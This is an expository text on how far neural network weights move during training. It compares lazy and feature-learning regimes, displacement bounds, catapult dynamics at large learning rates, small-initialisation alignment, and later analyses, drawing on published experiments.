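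Repeating the run at widths such as 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000, with several random starts at each, shows how these numbers depend on width. Holding ηT fixed across the runs tests a bound that depends on ηT, while stopping every run at the same loss shows how much movement a fit requires. If training is lazy under kernel scaling, D stays about the same, while each fourfold increase in width halves both the largest per-neuron displacement and the switched share. If the per-neuron displacement does not shrink as the network gets wider, the neurons keep changing what they respond to, and the network is learning features. A constant D is not evidence of feature learning, because lazy training also produces one.

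For deeper networks, Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021), in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, suggest a measurement that takes less computation and needs only the first-layer biases. Changing those biases affects the output much as changing the input does. They prove that the size of each bias step, divided by the learning rate and the error on the current example, is at least the network's slope with respect to the input at that example, divided by the largest singular value of the first weight matrix. Biases that barely move despite large errors therefore indicate that the function is flat around the training examples.

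The paper also gives an upper bound on the movement of the biases, with the smallest singular value in place of the largest. This bound fails when the first layer has more neurons than inputs. At a symmetric start the function is completely flat, so the bound implies that the biases cannot move, but the first step moves them.

### Measured distances at different widths

Du and colleagues measured two of the five quantities in their experiments, the largest per-neuron displacement and the share of switched pairs. Both fell as the width grew. The loss also fell faster in wider networks, and Du and colleagues suggest that this is because a wider network has a more stable Gram matrix, whose smallest eigenvalue therefore stays larger.

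Their theorem requires a width that grows like n⁶, which is out of reach for 1,000 examples, so the experiments show the effect at much smaller widths than the proof guarantees. They did not plot the total displacement, which could have stayed constant or even grown slowly while the per-neuron displacement shrank.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, measured the total movement of the weights. They used stochastic gradient descent to train networks with four hidden layers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. On the digits, they varied the width from 40 to 5,120 and the number of examples from 1,024 to 32,768. They stopped each run once the correct output exceeded every other output by at least 10 on 99% of the training data. This rule makes the comparison fair because every network had to fit its training data to the same standard.

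The weights' distance from their initial values mostly stayed constant or fell as the width grew, though in some experiments it rose slowly, roughly logarithmically, at very large widths. The bounds suggest a constant distance, because the layers' operator norms at initialization do not grow with width, so the gradient of the output hardly depends on width.

On the digits, the weights moved a distance of roughly 5 to 13. Under the usual formula for the networks' type of random initialization, the full weight vector starts with a length of about 15 at width 40 and about 130 at width 5,120. So a distance of 10 is two thirds of the starting length in the narrowest network and 8% in the widest. The narrow networks were not training lazily, even though their weights moved about as far as those of the wide ones.

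The distance also grew with the number of examples. With correct labels, it typically grew like that number to a power between 0.25 and 0.4, so 32 times as many examples would move the weights 2.4 to 4 times as far. For coin-flip labels, the formula for the linearised network gives a distance that grows at least like the square root of the number of examples, so the same increase would move the weights at least 5.7 times as far. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same tendency when they replaced some of the labels with random ones. The distance grew with the proportion of random labels, and more steeply for larger training sets.

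In their 2026 paper on smooth deep networks, Zhou and colleagues tested their bound of 4ηk on the squared displacement after k steps. They drew inputs at random from the unit sphere in five dimensions and used a simple target function whose main term was half the first coordinate. They trained networks of width 64, 128, 256 and 512, five times each. After a short initial phase, the squared displacement grew roughly in proportion to the number of passes through the data, and the weights of wider networks moved less.

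This agrees with the bound but is a weak test of it. The target has a mean square of only about 0.054, so the square-root bound would limit the squared displacement to 0.054ηk, about 75 times less than 4ηk. The bound 4ηk also does not depend on the width, so it cannot explain why the wider networks moved less. The experiment better supports the paper's main claim. The wider the network, the more closely its predictions followed those of the infinitely wide limit, and the gap shrank during most of training.

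### Forcing a network to be lazy

A network can stay near its starting weights and still perform badly. Chizat and colleagues showed this by scaling up a network's output by a factor α, which makes training lazier.

The first experiment used a two-layer ReLU network with 100 inputs, trained to imitate a small network with three hidden neurons. With a factor of 1/√m in front of the sum over the m hidden neurons, the test error increased with m, but with a factor of 1/m it stayed close to zero.

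They then trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with α ranging from 1 to 10 million. To check for laziness, they measured the share of activations that were the same after training as before, which is one minus the switched share. As α increased, accuracy dropped and then levelled off. In a second experiment, they made VGG-11 and a residual network seven to eight times wider. At the largest α, the measured share of unchanged activations averaged 100%.

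| Model on CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, normal training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide VGG-11, normal training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide residual network, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The training accuracies show that the lazy networks failed to fit their training data, despite having more than enough weights, so they did not overfit. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to poor conditioning, which makes the linearised network learn some directions extremely slowly. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of slow optimisation and the lack of learned features.

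Two other results suggest that the slow optimisation matters a lot. Linear classifiers trained on fixed image features, either hand-designed or random, reached 82% to 84% accuracy, and a linearised convolutional network with a specially designed architecture reached 77.4%. Both did better than the lazy networks but worse than normal training.

Lee and colleagues later found that a wide residual network stayed close to its linearised version, which does not contradict these experiments. Chizat and colleagues accept that very wide networks become lazy, and argue only that networks that perform well are far from that limit. Theorists have since tried to analyse networks that are not lazy. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, Wang (2026) cites the lack of meaningful feature learning in lazy networks as a reason to analyse training that leaves the starting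 region.

### Learning rates that are too large

A large learning rate can push the loss above its starting value, sometimes only temporarily, and the linear bound then no longer applies.

The dataset of a thousand identical examples shows how. Suppose the label is 1 and η = 10. The first step takes the output from 0 to about 4.9, and the next three take it to about −13, 37 and −27. The loss climbs from 0.5 to about 650. These swings push more and more neurons below zero, where they stop responding to the example. After four steps, only about 700 neurons are on, down from 5,000. The next step multiplies the error by about 0.3, whereas at the start the factor would have been −4. The output then settles at 1, with about 150 neurons still on.

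This kind of spike, called a catapult, appears in the log as a loss above its starting value, a large switched share and a path much longer than the displacement. After four steps the displacement is about 136, more than three times the linear bound of 40. The sum η Σ s_t is about 550 and remains a valid bound because it uses the errors that occurred. By the end of training the path is about 420 long, while the weights are about 126 from their start.

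Whether this happens depends on the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. For a smooth loss, a standard result guarantees that every step lowers the loss if η is below 2 divided by the sharpness. In this example the sharpness equals the share of neurons that are on. It starts at 0.5, well above the limit of 2/η = 0.2, and the switching lowers it to 0.07. With the random inputs of the running example, the sharpness starts at only about 0.005, so learning rates up to about 400 would meet the same condition.

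Real networks often approach the limit because their sharpness rises during training. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) summarises experiments by Cohen and colleagues (2020) in which the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then oscillated around that value. Cohen and colleagues named this the edge of stability. The loss then goes up and down over short periods, so a bound that relies on the loss falling at every step no longer applies.

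Wu and colleagues studied gradient descent with learning rate η on the logistic loss, for a linear classifier and n training examples whose classes are separated by a plane through the origin with margin γ. They proved that the loss may oscillate at first, but that it decreases at every step once it has fallen to 1/η or lower. It reaches that level within a number of steps of order max(η, n)/γ², up to a logarithm. If the learning rate is proportional to the total number of steps T, the final loss is of order 1/T², up to logarithms. They also constructed a dataset of two points on which a run whose loss decreases at every step can't do better than order 1/T. In an experiment on 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 8, larger learning rates led to a lower loss once the oscillation had ended.

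The distance bound survives in a different form. They compare the weights with a reference point that lies an extra η/(2γ) along the direction that separates the classes. This extra distance cancels the squared length of each step, however large η is. It follows from their inequality that after t steps the weights have moved at most

η/γ + (2 ln(γ²ηt) + √2)/γ.

For γ = 0.5, η = 10 and 1,000 steps, the bound is about 54, whereas the linear bound ηT is 10,000. The analysis extends to two-layer networks that stay near their starting weights, but the required width then depends on the learning rate.

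### Starting from small weights

Even a small displacement can switch many neurons if the starting weights are small, so measuring displacement alone is not enough. Suppose every starting weight in the running example were 1,000 times smaller. The bounds on displacement and loss would not change, so no neuron could move further than about 0.001 in 100 steps. But the inner products w_r·x would also start at around 0.001, so about 70% of the neurons could switch for a given input, compared with less than 0.1% before.

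*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) describes what the neurons do in this situation. Both layers of a ReLU network are trained by gradient flow, with starting weights of size λ/√m. While the output is still almost zero, the pull on each neuron stays nearly the same as at the start, and it turns the neuron much faster than it lengthens it. Most neurons end up pointing in one of a few directions that depend only on the data. The others have become inactive on every training input or started out pointing almost exactly the wrong way.

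The phase lasts for a total learning time proportional to ln(1/λ). For λ = 10⁻⁶ and inputs of length 1, one choice of the constants in the theorem gives a time of at least 3.5, if this λ is small enough for the dataset. Each output weight grows by at most a factor of 1,000 in that time, so it is still tiny.

Their theorem assumes that the function governing how the neurons turn has no saddle points. They also give a simple dataset on which this alignment makes training converge to a point that does not fit the data, even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited time. Proofs that very wide networks reach a global minimum rely on neurons pointing in every direction, and the early phase of training can destroy this variety.

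Such a run and a lazy run both log a flat loss and a very small displacement. They differ in the share of activations that have switched and in the angle between each neuron's current and starting weights. The angle is worth logging if the starting weights are small.

### What replaces the bound far from the start

When the weights move far during training, a small ball around their starting point no longer contains them. Two analyses from 2026 center the ball on a different point.

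In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) predict where training ends from the starting weights. They train both layers of a network with the factor 1/√m, using one example at a time. The inputs are normally distributed, and the linear target is β times the input's component along a fixed unit vector θ. At any width of four or more, infinitely many sets of weights fit this target exactly, and gradient descent would stay at any of them if it started there.

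From sufficiently small starting weights, every neuron provably turns towards either θ or −θ, depending on the sign of its output weight. The pull towards θ has the same strength whatever direction the neuron points in, because the average of the target times the input over any half of the input space is the same vector. A neuron's output weight and its component along its chosen direction reinforce each other and grow exponentially, while the rest of its weight vector stays about as small as it was. The network becomes large enough to fit the target only after the neurons have turned.

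The starting weights also determine how much each neuron contributes to the trained network's output. For each neuron, let G be the average of two starting values: the size of its output weight and the component of its input weights along the direction it aligns with. Among neurons with the same output sign, each neuron's share of the final contribution is proportional to G². This gives a prediction for every weight, and the squared length of the predicted weight vector is 4β√m. The trained weights end up close to this prediction, at a distance that is small relative to its length. With 1,000 neurons and β = 1, the predicted length is about 11. Since the starting weights are nearly zero, this is also about how far the weights move during training.

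In a run with two inputs and 1,000 neurons, it took 3,540 steps for every neuron to come within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of its direction, and 6,440 steps for the loss to fall below one millionth. In 20 runs at each of the widths 4, 16 and 64, the logarithms of the predicted and actual shares had a correlation of at least 0.948. The prediction is much more precise than a distance bound, but it covers only one very simple kind of target and requires knowing θ.

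Wang's theorem covers far more networks, including transformers, and says much less about each. It requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and one layer block near the output that is wider than the number of training examples times the number of outputs. The weights then stay within a radius R of some point where the gradient is zero, as long as the gradient norm remains above a chosen tolerance g. This point need not be where training ends. The radius satisfies

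R² = (distance from the start to that point)² + c L₀,

where c depends on how often the gradient points the wrong way near that point. With a common type of random start and some further assumptions, R is of the same order as the length of the starting weights. That is far more room than a lazy network uses.

Without such assumptions, c can be as large as about 4R/g. For L₀ = 0.5, a starting distance of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, R then comes to about 20, and a tolerance of 0.01 makes it about 200. A simpler argument gives the same dependence on g. If every step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖² and the gradient norm stays above g, then each step is at most 2/g times as long as the fall in the loss. Adding up the steps gives

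path length ≤ 2(L₀ − L_T)/g.

This inequality uses only logged quantities and does not require the weights to stay near their initial values. In the running example, where the loss falls by 0.00005 and the gradient norm is 0.022, it gives a bound of 0.0045, about twice the true path length. The bound becomes useless as the gradient approaches zero.

For the loss, Wang replaces the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix at the start with its value at the current step, so each step shrinks the loss by a factor that depends on the current eigenvalue. Wang proves that for almost every starting point this eigenvalue never reaches zero, but it could become arbitrarily small. The theorem therefore guarantees that the gradient norm eventually falls to g, but it doesn't bound the number of steps this takes or guarantee that the loss is low by then.
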